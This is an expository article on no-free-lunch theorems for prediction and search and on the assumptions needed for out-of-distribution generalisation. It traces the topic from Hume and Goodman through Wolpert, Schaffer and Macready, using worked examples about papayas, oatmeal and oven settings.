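# No-free-lunch theorems and the assumptions needed for out-of-distribution generalisation

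## The problem of induction and the terms of machine learning

A no-free-lunch theorem is a mathematical result about the limits of general-purpose learning. According to the best-known one, if every possible world counts equally, no rule for learning from data predicts better than any other on cases that the data did not contain. A program generalises out of distribution when its errors stay low under conditions that differ from those that produced its training data, for example when software trained on one hospital's X-rays accurately reads another hospital's. Both topics concern what a person has to assume about the world before past data can support a prediction about new cases.

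Philosophers worked on the problem of induction long before machine learning existed, and researchers still refer to their work. The online overview *No Free Lunch Theorems* begins with a sentence that David Hume published in 1739–40 and presents the prediction theorem as essentially a formal version of it.

### The missing premise

Bread of a certain appearance has always nourished the people who ate it, so they expect the next loaf that looks the same to nourish them too. In *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume argues that inferences like this need a further premise, that cases nobody has experienced resemble those people have experienced. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls this premise the Uniformity Principle and reconstructs Hume's argument against it as a dilemma.

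Hume recognised two kinds of argument, and neither can establish the principle that new cases will resemble old ones. Demonstrative arguments, such as those of geometry, establish only what nobody can deny without contradiction. But anyone can conceive without contradiction of a change in the course of nature, such as a loaf that looks like the others but poisons the eater, so no demonstration can establish the principle. Probable arguments start from experience and already assume the principle, so using one to support it would be circular. The online overview quotes Hume's statement of this result from *Of the probability of causes*, later in the *Treatise*, that even after two things have constantly gone together, "we have no reason to draw any inference" about objects beyond those already experienced.

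Hume considered the reply that bread has a power to nourish, which accounts for past meals and will account for future ones. He granted the power for the sake of argument, but asked why anyone should presume that it still accompanies the same look and feel. Experience shows at most that those particular loaves had it at that particular time. A modern answer to the problem of changing conditions is that the causal mechanisms behind the data stay the same while other things vary. This answer has the same form as the one about bread, and Hume's question applies to it too.

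Hume did not advise people to stop predicting. He thought that custom, a habit of mind that grows with repeated experience, leads people to infer the future from the past, and that they can hardly help it. One proposed way around the dilemma, which Henderson discusses, is to settle for less than certainty. Poisonous bread is conceivable, but that does not make it likely, and a proof that the next loaf will very probably nourish would escape Hume's objection to demonstrations. However, such a proof must start from some assignment of probabilities, and the no-free-lunch theorems address the case where every possibility starts out equally probable.

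In 1946, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman found a difficulty that remains even if one grants that the future will resemble the past, because it may do so in many incompatible respects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines "grue" relative to some future time t. A thing is grue if somebody examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. All emeralds could be grue without any of them changing colour, as long as those first examined after t were blue. Every emerald observed to be green before t is also grue, so the observations up to t fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet the first hypothesis implies that an emerald first examined after t will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

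Nothing in grammar or meaning singles out "green" or "grue" as the word fit for prediction, because the vocabularies they belong to can be defined from each other in the same way. Rudolf Carnap dismissed "grue" as a contrivance in 1947 because its definition mentions a date and the meaning of "green" does not. Goodman's answer uses a second invented word, "bleen", which applies to blue things examined before t and to green things not examined before t. People whose basic colour words were "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as it covers grue things examined before t and bleen things not examined before t. They would therefore find "green" the contrived word.

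Goodman's own solution was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning people have used it in far more past predictions. This is a plausible account of how people choose hypotheses, but like Hume's appeal to custom, it gives no independent reason to expect the choice to turn out well. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) offer another answer, which is to prefer hypotheses that depend on few features.

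### The learning problem

In machine learning, the problem of induction becomes a question about functions. The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces it with the example of a newcomer to a Pacific island who wants to tell tasty papayas from the others by their colour and softness. A papaya's colour and softness form an input, x, and its label, y, is 1 if it is tasty and 0 if it is not. A target function f, unknown to the newcomer, assigns the true label to each input. The training set consists of the m papayas the newcomer has tasted, written as pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ) with yᵢ = f(xᵢ). A learner, or learning algorithm, is any procedure that takes a training set and returns a rule h for labelling any papaya.

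How well h does depends on which papayas turn up. The textbook therefore posits a probability distribution D over inputs, also unknown to the learner, and defines the risk of h as the probability that it mislabels a fresh example:

risk of h = P[h(x) ≠ f(x)], with x a random draw from D.

Two papayas with the same colour and softness can taste different. To allow for this, D becomes a joint distribution over inputs and labels, a conditional probability P(y | x) replaces f, and the risk becomes P[h(x) ≠ y]. The training examples are usually also assumed to be independent draws from the same D as the fresh one. Even so, if 70% of the island's papayas are tasty, there is a small chance that none of the papayas in the training set are, so the guarantees in this field hold with high probability and not with certainty.

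A rule can make no errors on the training set and still predict new cases poorly. For example, a rule could repeat the known label for any papaya identical to one the newcomer has tasted and answer "not tasty" for all the rest. It would make no training errors, but if half of the island's papayas are tasty and exact repeats almost never occur, its risk is one half, the same as a coin toss. The textbook's remedy is to choose a hypothesis class in advance, which is a set of candidate rules from which the algorithm must pick. One such class contains every rule that calls a papaya tasty when its colour falls within some range and its softness within another. This restriction is a form of inductive bias, which is anything that makes a learner prefer one rule over another that fits the training data equally well. A learner can also allow a very large class and express its bias by ranking the rules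 in it.

Could a learner do without any bias? Tom Mitchell (1980), in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, argued that it could then only repeat its training data. His unbiased learner admits every conceivable rule and discards only those that contradict an example. On an input from the training set, the surviving rules all agree. On any other input they divide evenly between the two labels, so the learner has no ground for either answer. (The memorising rule for papayas does give an answer about new fruit, but only because somebody built in "not tasty" as the default, which is itself a bias and a poor one.)

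Choosing a bias from experience with earlier problems leads back to Hume's circle. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that learning which bias to use is another learning problem, so past successes favour a bias for the next task only on the assumption that the next task is like the earlier ones. They conclude that any method that makes meaningful predictions starts with a bias from outside the data. The learner's bias helps only to the extent that a corresponding structural assumption about the world is true. A structural assumption is a claim about how the data arise that rules out some of the worlds compatible with the training set.

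### When the conditions change

Suppose the newcomer sails to another island, where the papayas are of different varieties. Each island is an environment, a set of conditions under which data arise, with its own probability distribution. A distribution shift is a difference between the distributions of the training and test data, and out-of-distribution generalisation is low error on the test data despite that shift. Risk must now be stated for a particular environment, because the same rule can have different risks on the two islands. Worst-case risk is a rule's highest risk over a stated set of environments.

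Aaronson and colleagues give an example that shows how little the training data may determine. Engineers train a neural network to tell cats from dogs in photographs, and the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training photograph. The variable c is 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog, and p is 1 if that pixel is yellow and 0 if it is red. The intended rule is c. Another rule is c XOR p ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of c and p is 1.

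| Photograph | In the training data? | Answer of "cat" | Answer of "cat XOR pixel colour" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, red pixel | Yes | Cat | Cat |
| Dog, red pixel | Yes | Dog | Dog |
| Cat, yellow pixel | No | Cat | Dog |
| Dog, yellow pixel | No | Dog | Cat |

Both rules have zero risk in the red-pixel environment. Where all the pixels are yellow, "cat" still has zero risk, but "cat XOR pixel colour" is always wrong, so its worst-case risk over the two environments is 1. A million more red-pixel photographs would not distinguish the two rules. The target function is not identifiable from such data, meaning that the distribution of the available data and the stated assumptions together do not determine it uniquely.

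Aaronson and colleagues choose this case because nobody seriously expects a working image classifier to fail in this way, so its success needs explaining. They note that a neural network can represent the XOR rule nearly as easily as the intended rule. Under another parameterisation, corresponding to Goodman's other vocabulary, the XOR rule would be natural and "cat" would be complicated. Even when the training distribution, test distribution, sample and hypothesis class are all fixed, the outcome depends on which rules the algorithm is biased towards by default.

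### Mechanisms and interventions

A probability distribution describes which values occur together. To say what would happen if somebody changed one of them, researchers use a structural causal model: a set of equations, each producing one variable from its direct causes and a noise term. For the altitude A and the temperature T of a town, the model could be

A := N₁

T := g(A, N₂).

The sign := means that the right-hand side produces the left, so the equation cannot be rearranged as in ordinary algebra. N₁ stands for whatever led people to settle high or low, and N₂ for the weather and other influences on temperature. In the model, the two are independent. Each equation is called a mechanism, and so is the conditional distribution of a variable given its direct causes, which for temperature is p(t | a).

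An intervention replaces one or more mechanisms and leaves the others unchanged. If the inhabitants rebuild the town a thousand metres higher, they replace the equation for altitude, A, with a fixed value, and the unchanged equation for temperature, T, gives a lower temperature. If they heat the town's air with large stoves, they replace the equation for T, and the altitude stays the same. This asymmetry can't be inferred from a table of altitudes and temperatures alone, because the joint distribution factorises in either direction: p(a, t) = p(a) p(t | a) = p(t) p(a | t).

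The difference matters when there are two environments. The textbook chapter *Assumptions for Causal Inference* compares Austria with Switzerland. Austrians and Swiss founded their towns in different places, so the distribution of altitudes, p(a), differs between the countries, but the distribution of temperature given altitude, p(t | a), may be the same. If it is, a rule that predicts temperature from altitude is an invariant predictor, meaning that it relies on a feature whose relation to the label is the same in every environment under consideration.

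A rule that predicts in the other direction, from temperature to altitude, can fail when the proportion of high towns changes. In an invented example, every town is either low or high, and the chance of frost on a winter's day is 10% in a low town and 60% in a high one. In a country where one town in ten is high, a report of frost comes from a high town with probability 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.09), or 40%, so the better guess is "low". In a country where half the towns are high, the probability is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or about 86%, so the better guess is "high". The relation from frost back to altitude differs between the two countries even though altitude affects temperature in the same way in both.

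### Three questions about new data

The word "generalisation" covers three questions that need different answers. One concerns new examples from the same distribution P(x, y) as the training data, such as further papayas from the first island or new photographs with the usual red pixel. Since a new example may repeat an input from the training set, the no-free-lunch theorems for prediction use off-training-set error, which counts mistakes only on inputs that were not in the training data. Off-training-set error can differ widely from ordinary risk. When the same few inputs keep recurring, memorisation achieves a low risk but may do no better than guessing on all other inputs.

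The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that can occur under it, and photographs with a yellow pixel lie outside the training support. The target function has not changed, but the training distribution gives these inputs no probability, so even unlimited data from it would not determine the function's values on them. Goodman's emeralds are another example if the time of examination counts as part of the input, because every example in the notebook dates from before t. A shift is milder when rare inputs become common but none is new. When inputs change in frequency while the probability of each label given the input stays the same, the change is called a covariate shift. If the test inputs in such a shift all lie within the training support, a large enough training set will contain examples of the kinds that matter.

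The towns also illustrate the remaining question, which is about relations that change. Frosty days occur in both countries, so no input is new, but P(high | frost) rises from 40% to 86%. A learner that had estimated the first figure perfectly would make the wrong guess in the second country. Researchers call a feature spurious when it predicts the label in the training data through a relation that changes in other environments, so frost is a spurious sign of altitude. To correct its guess, the learner needs to know how many of the second country's towns are high, and no amount of data from the first country provides that number.

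## The no-free-lunch theorems for prediction, 1992–1996

The mildest way new data can differ from training data is to include unseen inputs from the same distribution. Between 1992 and 1996, David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute and the computer scientist Cullen Schaffer proved that even in this case, no learning algorithm has an advantage over another without an assumption about the target function.

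### From a doubt about training error to a conservation law

People often train a neural network by adjusting it until it reproduces the training labels, hoping that it will also label new inputs correctly. In *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* (1992), Wolpert proved that reasoning alone cannot establish any correlation between a rule's success on its training set and its error elsewhere. Anyone who fits a rule to data in this hope therefore relies on an assumption about the physical universe, usually without stating it.

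To prove this, Wolpert described learning in terms of triples of a target function, a training set and the rule that the learner returns. The usual Bayesian treatment calculates with the learner's own prior probabilities for the possible targets. Wolpert's description represents these separately from the targets' actual probabilities, so it also covers learners whose priors are wrong.

Schaffer worked from a preprint of Wolpert's results and made them widely known, according to Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). In *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (1994), Schaffer stated that good performance in some learning situations is offset by equally bad performance in others. If a learner's performance is defined as its accuracy on unseen inputs minus the one half it would get by guessing, its performance summed over all possible target functions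 is zero. Rao and colleagues, in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* (1995), quote Schaffer's slogan that "generalization is a zero-sum enterprise".

Wolpert published his own full account first as a working paper, Wolpert (1995), and then as two journal articles. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) set out the senses in which no algorithm is better than another without any assumptions. The companion article, *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, dealt with the exceptions. The name "no free lunch" came from the computer scientist David Haussler, according to a note in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021), a later review of the debate.

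### Eight kinds of oatmeal

Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the result with bowls of oats. A bowl is either hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes 2³ = 8 kinds of bowl. A target function labels each kind as tasty or not tasty, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible target functions.

Suppose somebody has tried six of the eight kinds and found none tasty. Both untried kinds are hot and bright, but only one reeks. The six known labels leave four of the 256 targets, one for each way of labelling the two untried kinds. However a learner uses the six labels, it must predict a label for each of the other two kinds. The table shows how many errors each of three learners makes under each remaining target, with the odourless bowl first and the reeking bowl second.

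| True labels | Learner answers "not tasty, not tasty" | Learner answers "tasty, tasty" | Learner answers "not tasty, tasty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not tasty, not tasty | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Not tasty, tasty | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tasty, not tasty | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Tasty, tasty | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Each learner makes no errors in one case, one error in two cases and two errors in one case. The only other possible pair of answers, "tasty, not tasty", gives the same counts, so every learner gets one of the two kinds wrong on average, the same as tossing a coin. If some of the six known kinds had been tasty, a different set of four targets would have remained, with the same pattern of errors.

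### The theorem and its proof

The general theorem uses zero-one loss, which charges 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Let X be a finite set of inputs, each with a label of 0 or 1. The training inputs may come from any distribution over X, as long as they leave some inputs unseen. The theorem then reads:

For every learning algorithm, the expected off-training-set error, averaged uniformly over all target functions from X to {0, 1}, is 1/2.

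The proof works by counting. Suppose X has N inputs, of which k occur in the training set and u = N − k are unseen. The 2ᴺ targets can be grouped by their labels on the k seen inputs. Each group has 2ᵘ members, one for each way of labelling the unseen inputs. All members of a group produce the same training set, so the algorithm returns the same rule h for each of them.

At any one unseen input, half of the targets in the group agree with h's label and half disagree, so the average error of h there is 1/2. Off-training-set error is an average of the errors at the unseen inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs, so its average over the group is also 1/2, whatever the weights. The same holds for every group and every choice of training inputs, which proves the theorem.

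Within a group, h makes exactly j errors for u!/(j!(u − j)!) of the targets, the number of ways to choose the j inputs where target and rule disagree. For u = 2, this gives the counts 1, 2 and 1 in the oatmeal table. The formula does not depend on h, so all algorithms have the same spread of results as well as the same average, which is more than the theorem states.

The theorems also require that the labels of the unseen inputs have no influence on which examples end up in the training set. A cook who always saved the tasty kinds for last would break this condition, because a kind's absence from the training set would be evidence that it was tasty.

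A version of the theorem for sequences is closer to Hume's example of bread. Someone eats oats every morning and predicts, from the previous days only, whether today's will taste good. Over three days there are eight possible histories. A rule must specify a prediction for each of the seven records that could exist before a meal (one for the first day, two for the second and four for the third), so there are 2⁷ = 128 rules. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that each rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three and three errors in one. A rule that predicts a third bad breakfast after two bad ones therefore has the same distribution of errors across the eight histories as a rule that predicts a good one.

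The theorem also covers labels that vary by chance. A target is then a list of probabilities, with p(x) the probability that a bowl of kind x is tasty. Under the uniform average, each p(x) is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. At an unseen x, a learner that answers "tasty" is wrong with probability 1 − p(x), and one that answers "not tasty" is wrong with probability p(x). Both probabilities average 1/2, and the labels of other kinds give no information about p(x). As Sterkenburg and Grünwald state the result, only the labels need the uniform average, and the inputs can follow any distribution over a finite or countable set.

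### Performance as a match between learner and world

If every algorithm has the same average, what makes one succeed in a particular application? Wolpert's answer is a formula that he introduced in 1992 and restated in simpler notation in his 2020 chapter. Write d for the training set, f for the target, h for the learner's rule and c for an amount of off-training-set error. Then

P(c | d) = Σ P(h | d) · P(f | d) · M(f, h),

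where the sum runs over all pairs of a target and a rule. In the simplest case, M(f, h) is 1 if rule h has error c when the target is f, and 0 otherwise. The first factor, P(h | d), describes the learning algorithm completely and contains nothing about the world. The second, P(f | d), is the probability of each target given the training set, and the choice of algorithm has no effect on it.

The inner product of two lists of numbers is large when their large entries fall in the same places. Wolpert's formula generalises this by using M to link every entry in one list with every entry in the other. An algorithm generalises well to the extent that it gives weight to rules close to the targets likely to occur in the world.

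The oatmeal table shows how the error rates of fixed algorithms depend on the probabilities of the targets. If, given the six tasteless kinds, the last two are also tasteless with probability 0.7 and each of the other three cases has probability 0.1, the learner that answers "not tasty" twice makes 0.7 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4 errors on average, which is an error rate of 20%. The learner that answers "tasty" twice has a rate of 80%, and the one that answers "not tasty, tasty" has a rate of 50%. If the case where both kinds are tasty has probability 0.7 instead, and the others 0.1 each, the first two learners' error rates are swapped. If each case has probability 0.25, all three learners have a rate of 50%.

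### Cross-validation and anti-cross-validation

The usual way to let the data choose an algorithm is cross-validation. The practitioner sets aside part of the training set, trains each candidate algorithm on the rest, and counts its errors on the part set aside. After repeating this with different parts, the practitioner picks the candidate with the fewest errors and trains it on the whole training set. Because each candidate is tested on examples it was not trained on, cross-validation appears to measure how well it predicts new examples.

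Wolpert replied by imagining the reverse procedure, anti-cross-validation, which picks the candidate with the most errors. In his 2020 chapter's version, two scientists choose from the same list of favourite algorithms, one by cross-validation and the other by anti-cross-validation. Each scientist follows a fixed procedure that turns a training set into a rule, so each counts as a learning algorithm and the theorem applies to both. They therefore have the same off-training-set error when averaged over all targets.

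For example, suppose the candidates are "answer with the most common label so far" and "answer with the least common label so far", and the data are the six tasteless kinds of oats. Whichever bowl the scientists set aside, the first candidate labels it correctly and the second does not. Cross-validation therefore selects the first candidate, which answers "not tasty" for both untried kinds. Anti-cross-validation selects the second, which answers "tasty" for both. These are the first two learners in the oatmeal table. Cross-validation does better under one of the four remaining targets, anti-cross-validation does better under another, and they tie under the other two.

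Wolpert admits that it is difficult to construct targets for which the reverse procedure wins, and that he can hardly imagine a scientist who would prefer it. He claims that the preference for cross-validation must correspond to some assumption about which targets are likely, and that nobody has been able to write this assumption down. Researchers argue about whether to favour smooth functions or short formulas, but none disputes comparing algorithms on hidden test data. Wolpert regards cross-validation as a formal version of the scientific method, in which scientists choose between theories by how well they predict later experiments. Other researchers defend cross-validation by asking how close its choice comes to the best candidate on a given list.

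The same difficulty applies to an algorithm's long record of success. In another of Wolpert's examples, Professor Smith and Professor Jones each supply an algorithm for every problem that comes up, and Smith's has done better on most problems so far. Saying that Smith's will do better on the next problem is itself a prediction about an unseen input. There are as many possible worlds in which Jones overtakes Smith as worlds in which Smith stays ahead. Ebtekar and colleagues make the same kind of point about learning a bias from earlier tasks.

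Wolpert's 1995 working paper contains a further result against cross-validation. It averages over the rules that learners might return rather than over targets, so it holds for any distribution over targets. Wolpert concluded from it that cross-validation cannot be a Bayesian procedure, and that the reverse procedure is better for one natural restricted class of algorithms.

### What the uniform average is for

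Wolpert accepts that the real world does not make every target equally likely, and says that this is why some algorithms work better than others in practice. In the 2020 chapter he describes the uniform distribution as a tool for proving things about other distributions. Since an algorithm's total over all targets is fixed, an algorithm that does well on one set of targets must do correspondingly badly on the rest. This is true however targets are distributed in the real world, so a user who expects good results is assuming that the target belongs to the set on which the algorithm does well.

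A learner can know that the distribution is not uniform and still gain nothing from it. Suppose it knows that an even number of the eight kinds of oats are tasty, which halves the number of possible targets from 256 to 128. If it has tried six kinds and all were tasteless, the last two must be either both tasteless or both tasty. Answering "not tasty" twice makes no errors in the first case and two in the second, answering "tasty" twice does the reverse, and giving one answer of each kind makes one error in either case. If the two cases are equally likely, all of these answers average one error. The learner's knowledge helps only after it has tried a seventh kind, when the label of the eighth follows with certainty. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, Rao and colleagues found more generally that performance balances out under any distribution with a suitable symmetry.

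Wolpert also extended the argument to distributions over targets. In his first 1996 article, he argued that for any two algorithms, as many distributions favour one as favour the other. This was his reply to any claim that the true distribution, whatever it is, would favour a particular algorithm. A uniform average over all possible distributions gives every target the same total weight by symmetry, so an algorithm's average performance over distributions equals its average performance over targets, which is the same for every algorithm.

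Wolpert's conclusions grew stronger over these years. In 1992 he wrote only that nobody can rule out, by reasoning alone, a universe in which all targets are equally likely. By 1996 he was calling uniform distributions the average case, and he placed the burden of proof on anyone who claims a formal justification for an algorithm. The theorem supports the 1992 statement, but the 1996 position needs a reason to give all distributions equal weight, and critics such as Sterkenburg and Grünwald deny that he supplied one.

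Some of Schaffer's first readers accepted the need for an assumption and carried on. One example is Webb's *The Law of Conservation of Generalization Performance*, part of a 1996 paper on Occam's razor, the preference for simpler rules. It concludes from the law that such a preference can help only on some subset of all possible learning tasks, then assumes that real-world tasks differ from the full set in ways that make the law inapplicable to them.

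### Where algorithms do differ

The proof depends on the loss function. With zero-one loss, every guess has the same average loss when all labels are equally likely. Many other loss functions lack this property. Wolpert showed that under quadratic loss, which is the square of the difference between the guess and the truth, some algorithms are better than others even under the uniform average.

Suppose people score their oats 1, 2 or 3, and all three scores are equally likely at every unseen input. The average squared error is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3 for a guess of 2 and (0 + 1 + 4)/3 = 5/3 for a guess of 1. An algorithm that always guesses 2 beats one that always guesses 1, before either has seen any data. Under zero-one loss the two would tie, because each guess is wrong two times in three.

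The best possible strategy here is to guess 2 every time, which ignores the training set, so this advantage has nothing to do with learning. Wolpert made the point by proving that any algorithm and its "randomized" version are equally good on average. One would expect this from the example, because the average loss from a guess depends only on its value. An algorithm that made the same guesses equally often, but shuffled them among the inputs without regard to the data, would do just as well.

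Algorithms with the same average error can also differ in their worst results. A learner that tosses a fair coin for each untried kind of oats makes one error in expectation under each of the four remaining targets. The learner that answers "not tasty" twice also averages one error across the four targets, but it makes two if both kinds are tasty. Someone who wants to limit the worst case, a goal known as minimax, therefore has a reason to prefer the coin. Wolpert found that cross-validation may have better minimax properties than anti-cross-validation, even under zero-one loss.

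One algorithm may also beat another by a wide margin on some targets, never lose by as much, and lose narrowly on many more targets, so that the wins and losses balance. In 2020 Wolpert speculated that this asymmetry might one day provide a reason to use cross-validation, but he noted that the theorems do not address it and left the question to future research.

### Unseen inputs or all inputs

Learners can also have different average errors if the seen inputs count. Suppose the eight kinds of oats are equally common, labels do not vary by chance, and two learners have tried the same six kinds. One repeats the known labels and guesses the other two, so its average risk is 2/8 × 1/2 = 1/8. The other reverses every known label and also guesses the rest, so its average risk is 6/8 + 1/8 = 7/8. Both have an average off-training-set error of 1/2. Wolpert excludes the seen inputs because, in his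 view, the ability to reproduce a training set is usually of no interest, and counting it can give misleading results.

Most of learning theory nevertheless uses ordinary risk, which measures error on a fresh draw that may repeat a training input. Users meet such draws in practice, and when labels vary by chance, a learner must still estimate the label probabilities even for inputs it has seen. Suppose again that p(x) is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the one recorded bowl of kind x was tasty. The probability that the next bowl of that kind is tasty is then 2/3. Past data therefore help predict future labels even under the uniform average, but off-training-set error excludes this case because the input has already been seen.

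The set of inputs that off-training-set error covers shrinks as data arrive. Grossman, Knill and Wolpert (1995), in *Off-Training-Set Error for the Gibbs and the Bayes Optimal Generalizers*, studied the Bayes-optimal learner, which makes the best use of the correct distribution over targets. They found that its expected off-training-set error can rise as its training set grows, if some inputs are more frequent than others. This can happen because common inputs are no longer counted once they appear in the training set, and the rare ones that remain may be harder to predict.

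In practice the two measures are often almost equal. If a feature is continuous, an exact repeat has probability zero and the two measures coincide. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a bound by Roos and colleagues for inputs with b binary features, where all combinations are equally likely. After n examples, the expected values of the two measures differ by at most n/2ᵇ. With 40 features and a million examples, the difference is less than one in a million.

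Despite that closeness, a guarantee about risk is not by itself a reason to trust a particular rule. The standard guarantees apply to a fixed target and cover all the training sets it might produce, whereas a practitioner has one training set and does not know the target. In his first 1996 article, Wolpert warns against concluding that a rule's off-training-set error is probably low just because the rule fits a large training set almost perfectly and comes from a class with a small VC dimension (the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way).

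A class containing only the hypotheses "always tasty" and "never tasty" has VC dimension 1. If a hundred different kinds of food all turn out tasteless, "never tasty" fits the data perfectly. But if all target functions were equally likely beforehand, half of the untried kinds would still be tasty on average, even though the chance of seeing a hundred tasteless kinds in a row would have been only 1 in 2¹⁰⁰.

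## The no-free-lunch theorems for search, 1997–2010

Wolpert and William Macready, both then at IBM, extended the no-free-lunch result from prediction to search, or optimisation, in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). In prediction, a learner is given examples and has to guess the labels of other inputs. A search algorithm instead chooses which inputs to examine, and it succeeds if one of them has a good value. For example, a baker with an unfamiliar oven wants a setting that makes good bread and does not care what the untried settings would have done.

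### Three oven settings

The search space X is a finite set of points, and an objective function f gives each point a value from a finite set Y. A search algorithm takes the list of points it has tried, with their values, and picks a point it has not tried. After m evaluations, a performance measure turns the m values into a score, such as the lowest value found. Running time and the values of untried points do not affect the score.

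This description fits most general-purpose methods, including genetic algorithms, which imitate natural selection. It leaves out methods such as branch and bound, which use the costs of partly built solutions. The theorem then reads:

For any sequence of m values, any two search algorithms obtain that sequence on the same number of objective functions.

Every performance measure therefore has the same average for all algorithms. The result also holds for algorithms that choose points at random, with probabilities in place of counts.

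Suppose the oven has three settings, low, medium and high, and a setting has value 1 if it bakes good bread and 0 if it does not. There are 2³ = 8 possible ovens. Plan A tries low and then medium, whatever the first result. Plan B starts with medium, then tries low if medium baked good bread and high if it did not.

| Values at low, medium, high | Plan A obtains | Plan B obtains |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
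| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Under either plan, each of the four possible results occurs for two ovens. Both plans find a good setting within two attempts for six of the eight ovens, as does any other plan. Both fail when no setting works, and plan A also fails when only high works, while plan B also fails when only low works.

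The proof is by induction on the number of evaluations. An algorithm always starts at the same point, and whichever point that is, the number of functions with a given value there is |Y| to the power |X| − 1. On all the functions that give an algorithm a particular sequence of m values, it visits the same m points, because it chooses each point based on the values seen so far. These functions agree at those points and take every possible combination of values elsewhere. The next point is new, so each value in Y occurs there for 1/|Y| of the functions. Therefore, if the number of functions that produce each sequence of m values is the same for all algorithms, the same holds for sequences of m + 1 values.

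The tie between search methods disappears if repeated evaluations count, as *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) points out. A baker who tried low twice would find a good setting for only four of the eight ovens. Many real programs do revisit points, and Wolpert and Macready deal with this by counting only distinct evaluations.

Averaged over all functions, hill climbing, which moves to the best neighbouring point, finds high values no sooner than hill descending, which moves to the worst. An algorithm that beats random search on some problems must also lose to it on others, so Wolpert and Macready warn against generalising from a comparison on a few test problems. They suggest the average over all functions as a minimum standard. If values run from 1 to 100 and the search is for a low one, ten evaluations have a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance of finding no value of 10 or less. If an algorithm's lowest value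 falls no faster than this on a practical problem, there is no sign that the algorithm suits the problem.

### Algorithms as vectors on a cone

Wolpert's formula for prediction expresses performance as a match between learner and world. He and Macready interpret its counterpart for search geometrically. For a given result, such as failure on both of the first two attempts, each plan becomes a list with one entry per oven, which is 1 if the plan gets that result with that oven and 0 otherwise. With the ovens in the table's order, plan A is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and plan B is (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0).

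By the theorem, every plan's list has the same number of 1s. As vectors, the lists therefore have the same length and make the same angle with the diagonal, the direction that gives every oven equal weight, so they lie on a cone around it. The actual probabilities of the ovens form another vector, and the chance that a plan gives the result is the inner product of its list with that vector. For example, if the oven in which only high works has probability 0.3 and each of the others has probability 0.1, plan A fails with probability 0.4 and plan B with probability 0.2.

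Wolpert and Macready use this picture to explain why search works in practice. Through years of work on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, researchers have developed algorithms that suit the instances they care about. They did not have to write down the probabilities of those instances, which Wolpert and Macready concede would be hard.

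### Changing objectives and uneven wins

The 1997 paper also covers objective functions that change between evaluations. At each step, a rule maps the current function to the next one, and no two functions map to the same function. Averaged over all such rules, the algorithms again perform equally well from the second evaluation onwards.

Two search strategies may not perform equally well under one particular rule of change. Suppose that after the first attempt the oven's settings shift by one place, so that medium now does what low did, high does what medium did, and low does what high did. A baker who tries low and then medium gets the same result twice and finds a good setting for four of the eight ovens, while one who tries low and then high succeeds for six. Knowing how conditions change helps here even though every starting function is equally likely.

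As in prediction, two search methods with the same average score can differ in how often they win by a given margin. Wolpert and Macready prove this with three points, here low, medium and high, and three values, here bread scores from 1 to 3. Anna starts at low, then goes to medium after a 1 or 2 and to high after a 3. Ben starts at medium, then goes to low after a 1 and to high after a 2 (his move after a 3 doesn't affect the argument). If low, medium and high score 1, 2 and 3, Anna gets 1 and 2 while Ben gets 2 and 3. No arrangement of scores gives Anna 2 and 3 while Ben gets 1 and 2. Suppose a judge awards two points for a 2 and a 3, none for a 1 and a 2, and one for anything else. Ben sometimes wins by two points and never loses by two, so for their averages to be equal, he must lose by one point more often than he wins by one.

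Another of their results fixes the objective function and averages over algorithms instead. If someone runs two algorithms on the same problem and then continues with only one, choosing the more successful one is no better than choosing the other, on average over all the algorithms that could have produced the results so far. As with anti-cross-validation, preferring the algorithm that has done better so far requires an assumption, in this case about how the algorithms relate to the problem.

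### Which sets of problems produce a tie

Nobody has to search all possible functions, so the next question was whether algorithms also perform equally on smaller sets. In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed that, when every function in a set has equal weight, all algorithms have the same average performance under every performance measure if and only if the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling the values of any function in it among the points always produces another function in the set.

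The three ovens with exactly one good setting form a closed set. Any plan finds the good setting on the first attempt for one oven, on the second for another and on the third for the last. Without the oven in which only high works, the set is no longer closed. A baker who tries high last now always succeeds within two attempts, while one who tries high first always fails on the first attempt. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) explains that in a closed set, even somebody who knows how many untried points have each value must treat every arrangement of those values among the points as equally likely.

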